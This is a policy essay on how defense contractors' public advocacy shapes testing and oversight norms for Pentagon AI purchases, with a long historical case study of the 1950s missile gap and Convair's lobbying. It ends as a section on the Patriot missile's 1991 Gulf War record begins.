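# How defense contractors' public advocacy shapes safety norms for military AI

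## How the Pentagon buys and tests AI, and how contractors join the debate

Defense contractors are companies that sell goods, software or services to a military. Many American ones also argue in public about military policy. Their executives write essays and books, testify before Congress, give money to candidates and sit on government advisory boards. Over the past decade, much of this advocacy has concerned how fast the armed forces should adopt artificial intelligence, how much testing it needs first, and whether anyone outside the military should limit its use. The companies profit more from some answers than from others. They also understand the technology better than most of the officials who buy it, which makes their claims hard for those officials to ignore or verify.

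The Pentagon (formally the Department of Defense, which the administration has also called the Department of War since 2025) buys and uses AI to sort drone and satellite footage, propose targets, steer drones and predict when equipment will need repair. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that wants tighter rules, cites a request of $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in 2026. Nobody outside government knows the Pentagon's total AI spending, partly because some of it is secret and partly because the software is built into so many other programs.

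### One imaginary tool, from need to update

Suppose the Army wants software that watches drone video and marks probable missile launchers, so that an officer can decide whether to strike them.

A Pentagon purchase starts with a requirement, a statement of what the military lacks. Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025), a guide from a procurement-law blog, describes this as the step that determines what the rest of the system buys. For decades the services wrote long justifications that needed several layers of approval at the Joint Staff. The Pentagon began to dismantle that process in 2025. Under the Department of War's memo *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), each service settles its own requirements, while a joint council ranks the military's most pressing shared problems once a year. The memo also calls for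 involving companies earlier, so a vendor may join the discussions before the requirement is written. The vendor knows how well current models find a launcher under camouflage netting, but the Army officer knows only what the vendor's slides show. If the finished requirement describes one company's product, that could be because the product is the best available or because the vendor sold it well, and the officer may be unable to tell which.

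The program's buyers then negotiate the contract. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, from November 2025, restates Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order from that March that software buyers use Commercial Solutions Openings and Other Transaction (OT) agreements by default. In a Commercial Solutions Opening, officials describe a problem and companies pitch solutions with white papers, slides and video demonstrations. An OT agreement is a contract exempt from most procurement rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* explains that everything in an OT agreement is negotiable, including rights to data. Terms signed long before the first test may therefore determine whether the Army's testers ever see the images used to train the vendor's model. The buyers may also lack certified data on the vendor's costs. A 1962 law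 requires contractors to certify cost data on some large contracts, but it exempts products that count as commercial. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has applied this exemption to licenses for a real targeting tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System.

The next stage is developmental testing, which is done during design to find and fix faults. Contractors and the government both run these tests, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office sets the policy, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The vendor's advantage is largest at this stage because it knows how its staff labeled the images, which earlier versions failed, and on what. Pentagon officials can ask for this information. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, once sent vendors worksheets with questions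 about their systems. But its own 2022 review, cited by Toh and Ayoub, found that contractors tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor."

Even a vendor that answers every question has some choice about which number to put first. Take invented figures. The tool examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. It flags 60 vehicles and is right about 45 of them. Its recall, the share of real launchers that it finds, is 45/50, or 90 percent. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 45/60, or 75 percent. Its accuracy counts every correct call, including the 935 ordinary vehicles that it rightly ignored, and comes to 98 percent. All of these are true. A company that advertises 98 percent has told no lie, yet one flag in four points at the wrong vehicle. (A tool that never flagged anything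 would score 95 percent.)

Operational testing puts the finished system in front of ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The Army's own test agency runs it, and for major programs DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent overseer of such tests, must approve the plan. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains how this should work for AI, mainly by dividing data into four sets. Training data is used to build the model, and validation data, from the same population, is used to tune it. Test data, which developers and testers share, is used to measure the trained model. The independent test set has no examples in common with the other three, and testers keep it from the developer. It must include unfamiliar conditions, so a tool trained to recognize launchers in the desert might be tested on launchers in snow and forest. This is the only step at which the buyer knows something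 the vendor does not. Testers must also judge the officer and the software together, including whether the officer notices when the software goes wrong.

The manual leaves a large gap by excluding generative AI, on the grounds that test procedures for it are not yet mature. If the vendor adds a language model that summarizes each proposed target, the manual's procedures do not cover that model.

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes legal review from testing, which people often confuse. In a law-of-war review, which has been Pentagon policy since 1974, lawyers assess whether troops could lawfully use a weapon. Senior officials conduct another review under Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons. The launcher tool would probably be exempt from that review as long as a person picks each target. Testing establishes what the system can do. All three draw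 on the same evidence, so the lawyers also lack any information the vendor withheld from the testers.

The official in charge of the program then decides whether to field the tool, and commanders decide how much to rely on it. Under the 2025 strategy, buyers are supposed to favor equipment that arrives sooner even if it does not meet every requirement. The vendor has the best idea of which shortfalls matter. Troops get the documentation, which under the manual should include a "model card" describing the model's capabilities and limits.

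The last stage, updating the model, is continuous. When launchers get new camouflage, for example, the vendor retrains the model on new video. Wood and Hamilton note that testing a new version can take longer than building the next one, and that small changes in data or training can shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace. The manual calls for each program to decide in advance what will trigger a retest, but the Army relies on the vendor to report what it changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It orders agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders them to bring in the newest models rapidly. Agencies could satisfy both orders on paper by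 approving changes that nobody has had time to examine.

### Who the vendors are

The prime contractors are the large, long-established defense companies: Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Boeing. By Toh and Ayoub's count, Lockheed alone took in $76 billion from defense contracts in fiscal 2025. The primes depend on large programs that run for decades, but they can also do well under faster buying, even though it lets newcomers in. Most of the money spent through OT agreements has gone to primes, and the 2025 strategy also promises companies bigger and longer deals.

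Defense technology firms have more at stake in how quickly the Pentagon buys. The best known are Palantir, which sells data analysis software, and Anduril, which makes drones and the software that runs them. Each earned a little over $900 million from the Pentagon in fiscal 2025, around an eightieth of Lockheed's total. Investors valued Anduril at $60 billion in 2026, about 66 times its Pentagon revenue. Much of that valuation depends on contracts the company has yet to win, so a policy that brings those contracts forward is worth a great deal to its owners now. Smaller firms worry about surviving the "valley of death", the industry's term for the gap between a successful prototype and a production contract, when a startup can run out of cash.

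AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose models and sell them mostly to civilians. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four of them agreements worth up to $800 million in total. That is little money for companies of their size, but faster military adoption also brings them a prestigious customer and closer ties to a government that could regulate them. However, a laboratory's civilian customers and employees may object to military uses, and its usage policy, the contractual limits on what customers may do with a model, can conflict with what commanders want. The categories of contractor also overlap. Anthropic, for example, has supplied its model to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems.

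### What counts as a safety norm

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how much testing, human judgment and proof a weapon or AI system needs before and during use. Some norms are written down, such as the statute that requires DOT&E's approval of test plans, Directive 3000.09, and the contract clauses that the White House ordered in 2026. Anyone who wants to change these norms has to change the text, and other people can usually see the change.

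Unwritten norms are harder to observe than written ones. The testing manual tells testers to define what an adequate test is and suggests measures, such as how much the test data differs from the training data, but it sets no passing score. The Pentagon's developmental test office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. When testing can't be comprehensive, someone has to judge when to stop, and that judgment depends on habit, budgets and what superiors seem to want.

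The same goes for how much risk people think is normal. Hegseth told an audience of officers and executives in November 2025 that "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should tolerate more failed purchases so that fewer troops go without equipment. That seems sensible for a spare radio, but the two risks are less separate for the launcher tool, because a fault that a shortened test misses goes into the field with the software. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), a think tank, makes a similar argument that test-safety rules should reflect the different risk to life that uncrewed systems pose. This is reasonable on the test range, where a drone can crash without killing a pilot, but it doesn't address the risk to whatever the drone later hits.

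Written norms can also weaken without being formally repealed. The Defense Innovation Unit removed its responsible-AI guidelines from its website in 2025, and Toh and Ayoub could not establish whether anyone still follows them.

### How vendors make their case

Public advocacy takes many forms, and the same few people turn up in several of them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Toh and Ayoub document these examples:

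- Essays. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, published *The Defense Reformation* in October 2024, a 4,000-word call for speed and deregulation in the face of China.
- Testimony. Sankar told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with OT agreements.
- Joint letters. The Software in Defense Coalition wrote to senators that year to make the same complaint.
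- Advertising. An Anduril video from the summer of 2026 sets quotations from Roosevelt, Kennedy and Reagan against footage of its weapons.
- Demonstrations. At Palantir's own showcase in March 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer presented the Maven Smart System.
- Campaign money. AI investors and companies created a political fund, Leading the Future, in August 2025 to oppose candidates who want to slow AI deployment.
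- Lobbying. Palantir spent about twice as much on it in 2025 as in 2020.
- Advisory bodies. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired a national commission on AI while investing in AI startups. Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law in 2021.
- The revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies it buys from. Michael Obadal went from Anduril to the Army's second-highest civilian post in 2025, and said he would recuse himself from most matters that affect the company's finances.

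None of this is illegitimate in itself. If the Army wants to find launchers, it has to ask someone what software can do, and the people who build it are the obvious ones to ask. The vendors are also right in their main complaint, that weapons take too long to deliver. According to GAO, the average major weapon program in 2019 expected to take about 10 years to deliver a first capability. By 2025 the figure was about 12 years, and in 2026 GAO found that it had risen again. Delays can get people killed, because a counter-drone weapon can't protect anyone while it awaits approval. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth was still trying to shorten the approvals for those weapons as late as November 2026.

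Vendors tend to blame the delay on rules and reviews. GAO's auditors call testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it exposes the optimistic promises that programs start from, and they say it then gets blamed for the lost time. Buying in haste can also waste money. The Army bought augmented-reality headsets for soldiers from Microsoft under an OT agreement, and the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept them. The program produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which GAO reports do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

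### Five questions for every case

A vendor can be self-interested and still be right, so pointing out its interest tells us little about whether its claims are true. Five questions are more useful for judging those claims, and they apply as well to a 1950s missile as to a language model.

1. What was claimed? The exact words matter, as the 98 percent figure shows.
2. What did the speaker stand to gain? This covers share prices and future contracts as well as the sale at hand.
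3. What was decided? A speech by an official is weaker evidence than a signed contract, a budget line or a changed rule.
4. Would it have been decided anyway?
5. Who could check the claim, and did they have the data, the staff and the freedom to publish?

The fourth is the hardest. Sankar asked for wider use of OT agreements in 2023, and Hegseth made them a default for software in 2025, but that sequence doesn't show that Sankar influenced the decision. Congress first gave the Pentagon this kind of authority in 1989. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, complained on September 10, 2001, two years before Palantir existed, that burdensome rules were driving businesses away from the Pentagon. Officials may also promote executives who argue well for what the officials already want, in which case the influence runs the other way. China's military growth and the war in Ukraine pushed vendors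 and officials toward the same conclusion at the same time. Companies also ask for many things, and outsiders mostly remember the requests that were granted.

Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* lists civilian leaders, service chiefs, Congress and contractors as longtime rivals for influence over acquisition decisions. Toh and Ayoub argue that the industry's framing of AI as the difference between winning and losing wars has contributed to shortcuts in buying and testing. That is plausible, but they mostly show that spending, appointments and rhetoric came before policy changes, which doesn't establish that they caused them. Better evidence would be a rule that copies a company's draft, an official who changed position after hearing from a vendor, or a provision that only one seller wanted.

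Vendors may still have made a difference even though officials already favored speed, because advocacy can change the timing of a decision or its detailed terms. In the defense law for fiscal 2016, a passage of fewer than 150 words let the Pentagon move successful OT prototypes straight into production, and OT agreements have since passed $100 billion in total. Some push for faster buying was probably coming whatever the companies said, but that doesn't establish who proposed the passage.

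## The missile gap, 1957–1961

In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), a supposed lead that politicians and journalists called the missile gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during those years. An executive at Convair, which made the first American ICBM, the Atlas, helped spread the alarm. He tried hard to get the government to raise its estimates of Soviet ICBMs and had an obvious commercial reason to do so, but it is much less clear that he had any effect on them.

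### From bombers to missiles

The missile gap scare began with bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers, which might have had the range to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviets had about twice that many. It then projected future production from the floor space of the Moscow factory, a second factory it expected the Soviets to build, and a "learning curve" that American aircraft companies used to predict how output grows with practice. In the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies jointly predicted that the Soviets would have as many as 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

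Economists at the CIA discredited this "bomber gap" by reading tail numbers in photographs. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19, so the economists concluded that the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the estimate assumed. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in a book chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the controversy by Bird and Bird. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali added that the Soviets had repeatedly flown the same planes past the attachés, though Kaplan says that nobody has confirmed this.

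The Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October, before the bomber estimate had done much damage to anyone's reputation. In November, U.S. intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas ICBMs in 1961. Kaplan found no solid evidence for the figure of 500, which Air Force intelligence had in effect carried over from its bomber estimate.

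That same month a presidential commission finished the secret Gaither Report, which warned that a surprise attack might soon destroy most American bombers on the ground. The commission wanted 600 American ICBMs by mid-1963, rather than the 130 the Pentagon planned. The report's contents quickly leaked to the press. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop popularized the phrase "missile gap", and in January 1959 a retired general asked in *The Growing Missile Gap* (Phillips 1959) whether the Soviet Union would soon be able to attack without fearing retaliation. Democrats saw a political opportunity. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri had demanded a special session of Congress over Sputnik (American Heritage, *Ike Shrugged Sputnik*), and Senator John F. Kennedy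 used the gap in his 1958 Senate race and again when he ran for president in 1960.

### The forecasts and the count

The agencies lowered their forecasts over time, but the forecasts remained far too high. The 1957 row below comes from the Arms Control Association, and the other rows come from a CIA history in Bird and Bird.

| Forecast made | For | CIA and most agencies | Air Force | Actually deployed |
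|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 500 | 2 (end of 1960) |
| February 1960 | Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The Air Force's 500 in the first row may be a mistake. Howard Stoertz, a CIA analyst who worked on the estimates, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* that the agencies at first more or less agreed on 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Kaplan says the same. By February 1960 the CIA and the Air Force both estimated 35 for that year, almost nine times the actual number. They disagreed about later years.

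Sources for the last column give either two or four Soviet missiles for 1960. CIA analysts who later reconstructed the whole Soviet program counted four launchers as of mid-1960. The Arms Control Association, drawing on a 1997 reference work, counts two ICBMs deployed by the end of the year. Neither explains the discrepancy. The most likely reason is that one figure is for launchers and the other for missiles, because a launcher can stand empty. Analysts may also differ on whether a launch pad at the Soviet test range counts as deployed. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, because both numbers are far below 35.

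### Convair goes to the CIA

Thomas Lanphier was a famous wartime fighter pilot. He had been Symington's assistant when Symington ran the Air Force, and then president of the Air Force Association, which lobbies for the service. By 1958 he was a vice president of Convair, a division of General Dynamics. That summer he told Symington that the CIA was missing most of the Soviet Union's missile tests.

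Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told Symington in late July that the Soviets had tested six ICBMs. Symington met Dulles again on August 6 and brought Lanphier. *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, written later that month, sets out their case. One of their sources counted about 80 long-range firings in 1957 and 1958, and another counted about 55. When Dulles asked where the figures came from, they replied, "From your own and other elements of the national intelligence system."

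Lanphier, an arms company's vice president, sat in the CIA director's office and quoted what he said was the government's own secret intelligence. He later said in WGBH's *Interview with Thomas Lanphier, 1986* that companies had to plan for future threats without official access to intelligence, and that they had other ways of getting it. In 1954, he recalled in the same interview, Convair's chief engineer heard through the "jungle grapevine" about a much lighter hydrogen bomb. The leak may well have improved the Atlas missile, because when a visiting scientific committee asked why it needed five engines, the engineer produced a three-engine design that he had already drawn up in secret.

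The information leaked in 1958 was less reliable. Dulles had a committee look for the additional tests that Lanphier's sources had alleged, and it found none. The best guess was that the sources had included shorter-range missiles in their count. The Soviets had fired about 300 of those, and an American radar in Turkey could detect launches at both test ranges. Stoertz, who took notes at the August meeting, said that the CIA never learned where the allegation had started.

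Lanphier also made a better argument, which exposed a real flaw in the CIA's estimate. Convair's engineers thought a missile needed at least 20 test flights before anyone could call it reliable, and the Atlas program planned about 100 by the time 64 missiles were operational. The Soviets therefore could not go from six tests to 500 working missiles in two or three years. Either the CIA had missed many tests or its forecast was far too high. Lanphier wrongly chose the first explanation, which would help Convair sell missiles. Over the following months, Dulles's staff came to accept the second.

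Other people from industry helped bring the estimate down. In August 1959 Dulles convened a panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, with military officers and members from two other companies' laboratories. The panel had expected 20 to 30 new Soviet tests since its last meeting but learned of only 15. It concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate", whereas the agencies had earlier believed it was a crash program. American contractors also told CIA analysts what it takes to build missile bases. The analysts calculated that a large Soviet force would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no sign of such an effort. These experts worked for companies that would have profited from a bigger threat, but Dulles had asked them specific questions and given them the evidence.

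### Eisenhower's answer

Symington took his letter to President Dwight Eisenhower on August 29, 1958. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide, wrote up the conversation the next day in *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, now published by the Office of the Historian. Eisenhower, who had read the letter, said that Lanphier "cannot possibly get information that reflects the full process of the evaluation system". He explained that junior intelligence officers see scraps of reporting, much of it dubious, without seeing how anyone has weighed it. He also said that the bomber forecasts of two years earlier had led to mistakes in American programs, and that the Soviets had built only a small fraction of what "certain people" predicted.

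Eisenhower had private reasons for confidence. Goodpaster had investigated the vanished bomber gap for him, and U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956. Symington knew nothing about the flights, so Eisenhower's assurances that all was well must have seemed complacent to him.

The president then said that when a project looks good in development, the government sometimes puts it into production too early. Engineers then have to stop developing it and correct mistakes that "a little more time on development would have avoided." His example was the M-47, an Army tank from the early 1950s. He still expected ICBMs to be very useful once the military had confidence in them, and he accepted that America's late start was a disadvantage.

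Lanphier kept pressing his case in speeches, and Time magazine called him an "overzealous missilemaker" who seemed to prove Eisenhower's private suspicion that such people were stirring up demand for missiles. He resigned from Convair amid accusations that he was drumming up business for it, then campaigned publicly for six months. In 1986 he still denied any political motive but acknowledged that Eisenhower had seen his conduct as an example of undue influence. According to WGBH's interviewer, Lanphier also took credit for getting the U-2 sent north to look for missile sites. Stoertz rejected the premise, saying that the CIA had been looking for such sites all along and that the U-2 was already doing what it could.

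Stoertz, who had good reason to resent Lanphier, saw in him "a certain amount of vested interest" but also real technical knowledge and conviction, so it would be a mistake to dismiss Lanphier as a cynic. People at Convair felt short of money and assumed that their Soviet rivals had all they wanted.

The company's stake was large, though, and it depended on timing. A better missile, the Minuteman, was due in the early 1960s, and the administration expected it to close any gap. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* presented the choice as waiting for Minuteman and the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris, or building more of the Atlas and Titan missiles the country already had. Convair could expect many more orders only if the danger came before Minuteman was ready. In early 1959, Time reported, Air Force missile officers proposed adding 200 Atlases to a planned force of 90, for about $2.5 billion.

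### Building a missile while testing it

Eisenhower's tank story was a warning about what defense planners call concurrency, which means producing a weapon while still testing it. In a sequential program, engineers finish the design and testers find the faults before the factory starts production. Overlapping these steps can save years if the design is sound. If it isn't, the military has to repair or scrap weapons it has already bought, and crews may have to rely on them in the meantime.

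The Air Force chose concurrency for the Atlas, producing and deploying the missile while still testing it. In November 1954, General Thomas White, then vice chief of staff, made getting the missile into service the immediate goal, according to *White vs. LeMay* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013). By August 1958 the Air Force had scheduled 24 operational Atlases for 1960, although the longest flight by a relatively complete Atlas was 2,600 miles, according to Symington's letter, and the intended range was about 6,000. General Curtis LeMay, who preferred bombers, predicted that the Atlas would become reliable only after "long and bitter experience in the field."

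The gamble sped up deployment. The Air Force put three Atlases on duty in California in September 1959, five years after White's order and a few months before the first Soviet ICBM went on duty.

The case for reliability is weaker. Several early test missiles failed in public, which added to the impression that America was behind. The U.S. Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958) called Atlas and Titan "expensive and complex" and treated their reliability and accuracy as unproven. A year later Air Force missile officers told Time that nine of the last eleven Atlas test flights had succeeded. But those officers wanted 200 more missiles, and the Pentagon had no independent overseer of operational testing until 1983. Test flights prepared by engineers are also a poor guide to how crews would perform in a war.

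Besides its accidents and launch failures, the early Atlas was the kind of weapon the alarm was about, one that the Soviets could destroy before anyone used it. The first Atlases stood above ground and took more than 15 minutes to fuel, while the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, could hope for only about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. Convair's later versions were supposed to go into protected underground sites, which would have helped. Still, buying more missiles was not the same as making the deterrent safer, though Lanphier's side tended to sell it that way.

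### Colonels on the payroll

Lanphier was one of many former officers in the arms business, and in 1959 Congress began to ask about the others. Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois released figures showing that 88 of the top 100 contractors employed 721 former officers with the rank of colonel or above. Time reported that Lockheed had 60 of them and General Dynamics had 54. "They didn't hire those 721 merely for their military knowledge," said Douglas, who suspected that the companies were paying for influence.

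Representative Alfred Santangelo of New York had just proposed an amendment to the military budget that would have barred contracts with any company that hired a general who had been on active duty within the previous five years. The House rejected it by 147 votes to 125, which was close for such a drastic measure. A House subcommittee under Edward Hébert then sent out 840 questionnaires asking whether former officers had solicited business, and Hébert announced hearings. He said it was fine for companies to hire former officers for their ability but wrong to hire them for their contacts. Some members of Congress also wanted to stop retirement pay for officers who went to work for contractors.

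The companies replied that no single officer could award a contract, since hundreds of people had to agree first. They said they needed the expertise. The head of the Atlas team at Convair, for instance, was a former Air Force lieutenant colonel who had made his reputation in industry. One manufacturer added that the worst pressure for contracts came from congressmen, and Santangelo himself had complained that New York wasn't getting its share.

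Douglas's count of job titles shows how common the practice was, but not which of the 721 people worked as engineers and which as fixers. Santangelo's rule wouldn't have covered Lanphier. He was a colonel in the reserves, and his value to Convair came mostly from old friendships with a senator and with Air Force officers who talked to him. People have continued to move between contractors and government, as Michael Obadal did in 2025 when he went from Anduril to the Army's leadership.

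### The farewell address

Eisenhower gave his farewell address on television on January 17, 1961, three days before Kennedy took office. The Eisenhower Library lists papers documenting how the speech was prepared. The first memo about a last speech dates from May 20, 1959, and within a week the president wrote to his brother Milton about it. The White House speechwriters' files include an April 1960 memo on George Washington's farewell. A full draft existed by December 21, and Milton marked up another draft on January 7. The library also holds a 1985 letter in which Ralph Williams, who worked on the speech, discussed the origin of the term "military-industrial complex".

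In his farewell address, Eisenhower said that the combination of a huge permanent military and a large arms industry was new in American life. He told the public to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex." The words "or unsought" extend the warning beyond lobbyists who know they are exaggerating a threat to executives who sincerely believe in it and towns that depend on a missile plant.

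Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The "Military-Industrial Complex" Myth* (2004) objects that critics forget the rest of Eisenhower's speech. He said that the country had an "imperative need" for this industry and blamed communist aggression for the Cold War. The correction is fair, even though the magazine is published by the association that Lanphier once led. But Eisenhower thought the country needed the industry and still distrusted its advice. In a less frequently quoted passage, he also warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite".

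The speech names no company, and planning for it began before the autumn of 1960, when the missile gap was most prominent as a campaign issue. Lanphier believed he was one of its targets, which is plausible given what Eisenhower was saying in private, but unconfirmed.

### Photographs from orbit

The CIA had trouble disproving the missile gap because it had to show that the missiles did not exist. U-2s could photograph suspected launch sites but could not search the whole Soviet Union, and Eisenhower had grounded the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of Soviet protests. Flights over Soviet territory ended after the Soviets shot down a U-2 on May 1, 1960. Meanwhile, Strategic Air Command officers gave briefings claiming that missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The CIA could not refute these claims with photographs of empty sites because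 the missiles might be somewhere it had not photographed.

In August 1960 the first successful mission of Corona, a secret CIA satellite program, brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were blurry, and analysts needed months of further missions to interpret them. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev's missile program was mostly bluff. The June 1961 estimate still allowed for 50 to 100 Soviet ICBMs. By September, satellites had covered so many suspected sites that intelligence agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still dissented.

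By that time, according to Bird and Bird, Washington had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programs since the Soviet launches of 1957. In August 1958, Symington understood the plan to be for 120 to 130 ICBMs by 1962. By early 1959, the plan was for 200 by mid-1963. Convair's gains were more modest. The Air Force fielded 11 Atlas squadrons, compared with nine implied by the early 1959 plan and 29 implied by the missile officers' proposal.

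### Who made the gap?

Contractors didn't start it. The forecast of 500 missiles came nine months before Lanphier walked into Dulles's office, and it came from government analysts.

The Air Force is a stronger suspect, because it had supplied most of the analysis of Soviet bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for a large American one. John McCone, who later ran the CIA, said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with John McCone, 1986* that the Pentagon had used the faulty estimate for political purposes. Stoertz, who knew many of the officers, was more charitable. He thought that people who had spent their careers building a nuclear strike force naturally assumed that any sensible great power would do the same.

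Self-interest was a poor guide to who was right. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a reason to favor low estimates of the Soviet threat. Other analysts discounted their estimates partly for that reason, but those estimates turned out to be the closest. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet it was wrong by a factor of nearly nine. Everyone except the Army and Navy started out convinced that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy America's bombers, so they found it implausible that the Soviets would build too few missiles to do that.

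Khrushchev deliberately encouraged the Americans to overestimate his missile force. The historian John Prados told an audience at the JFK Library that a Soviet spy, an American colonel named William Whalen, had access to the US national intelligence estimates. Khrushchev could therefore find out what the Americans believed while he was deceiving them. Naftali added that Khrushchev was bluffing because he was behind and feared that the Americans would exploit their lead.

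Party politics kept the claim of a missile gap in public debate after the forecasts had begun to fall. Dulles briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles in July 1960, and in October Kennedy said on television that the Soviets were going to be ahead in the early 1960s. Day argues in *Of myths and missiles* that this wasn't simply dishonest, since much of Siberia was still unphotographed and a candidate could reasonably side with the Air Force. As president, Kennedy joked on a White House tape that he had been one of the "patriotic and misguided" men who had spread the myth.

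Contractors' influence was narrower. Lanphier told Symington that subordinates were hiding Soviet tests from the CIA director, and Symington took the charge to the president. RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, made the fear intellectually respectable. In January 1959 its analyst Albert Wohlstetter published an influential article about how easily a first strike could cripple American bombers. RAND's numbers were out of date by then because the CIA had stopped sending its estimates to contractors after 1958, so RAND saw only Air Force figures. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they assumed an attack with 150 or 250 missiles, and did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

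The Democrats would almost certainly have run on the missile gap without Lanphier, because they could cite Sputnik, the leaked Gaither report, the Air Force's figures and Khrushchev's statements. Lanphier's best chance of changing a decision was to persuade Dulles or Eisenhower, and he failed with both.

### Is the AI race another missile gap?

People who doubt that America is in an AI race with China sometimes cite the missile gap, and companies such as Palantir warn about China in terms similar to Lanphier's. The comparison is partly sound, because the seller of a weapon is again describing the threat that the weapon is meant to meet, and much of the evidence is secret. Complaints about red tape also date from that era. While Richard Nixon was vice president, a Harvard business professor quoted in *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* asked whether arms production had become a contest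 between Soviet enterprise and American bureaucracy.

The most useful parallel with military AI is the tendency to treat what a rival could do as what it will do. Early forecasts gave the number of missiles the Soviets could build. It was only in January 1960 that Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that an estimate now showed what they probably would build, and critics accused the administration of manipulating the figures. A claim that China could put a language model in charge of a drone swarm raises the same question of whether anyone has seen this happen or has only worked out that it is possible.

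The comparison is weaker in other respects. No American had seen a Soviet ICBM in 1958, whereas anyone can download and test some Chinese AI models today. China is also a far stronger industrial competitor than the Soviet Union was. According to Naftali, Soviet leaders were worrying about collapsing apartment balconies at about the time Americans imagined hundreds of Soviet missiles. A false alarm about one rival also doesn't mean the next alarm is false, and the Soviets did eventually build a very large missile force.

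Military AI is also harder to count than missiles. Satellites can find missile launchers, which are large and stay in place. They can find data centers too, but they can't show how well an army's targeting software works or whether its officers trust it. Symington said that America was falling behind, which photographs could disprove. Today the claim is often that America is narrowly ahead and must hurry to stay there, and a company that makes this claim can treat almost any evidence as a reason to hurry.

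A mistake about AI could also leave less time for correction. The Air Force needed years to build its missiles, so Washington had some time to discover its error before it finished paying for them. Software can reach troops in months, before anyone has checked either the threat or the product. Eisenhower could turn Lanphier away because he had photographs that Convair had never seen, but officials who buy AI usually have less data than the vendor.

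## The Patriot missile's record in the 1991 Gulf War

In early 1991, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and U.S.-made Patriots, part of an air defense system built by Raytheon, tried to intercept them. Millions of people watched on television as Patriots exploded in the night sky, yet officials still got the system's record badly wrong. President George H.W. Bush announced that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. Nineteen months later, government auditors could find strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of the engagements.

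### From radar echo to launch

The Army originally wanted Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe. A battery, the basic unit, has a radar, a control station for the crew and eight launchers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how they work together. The radar sends out pulses, and whatever they hit appears on the crew's screens. If an object has a Scud's characteristics, such as speed and altitude, the computer predicts where a Scud would be at the radar's next look and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If an object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a Scud, and the battery can fire if it is within range.

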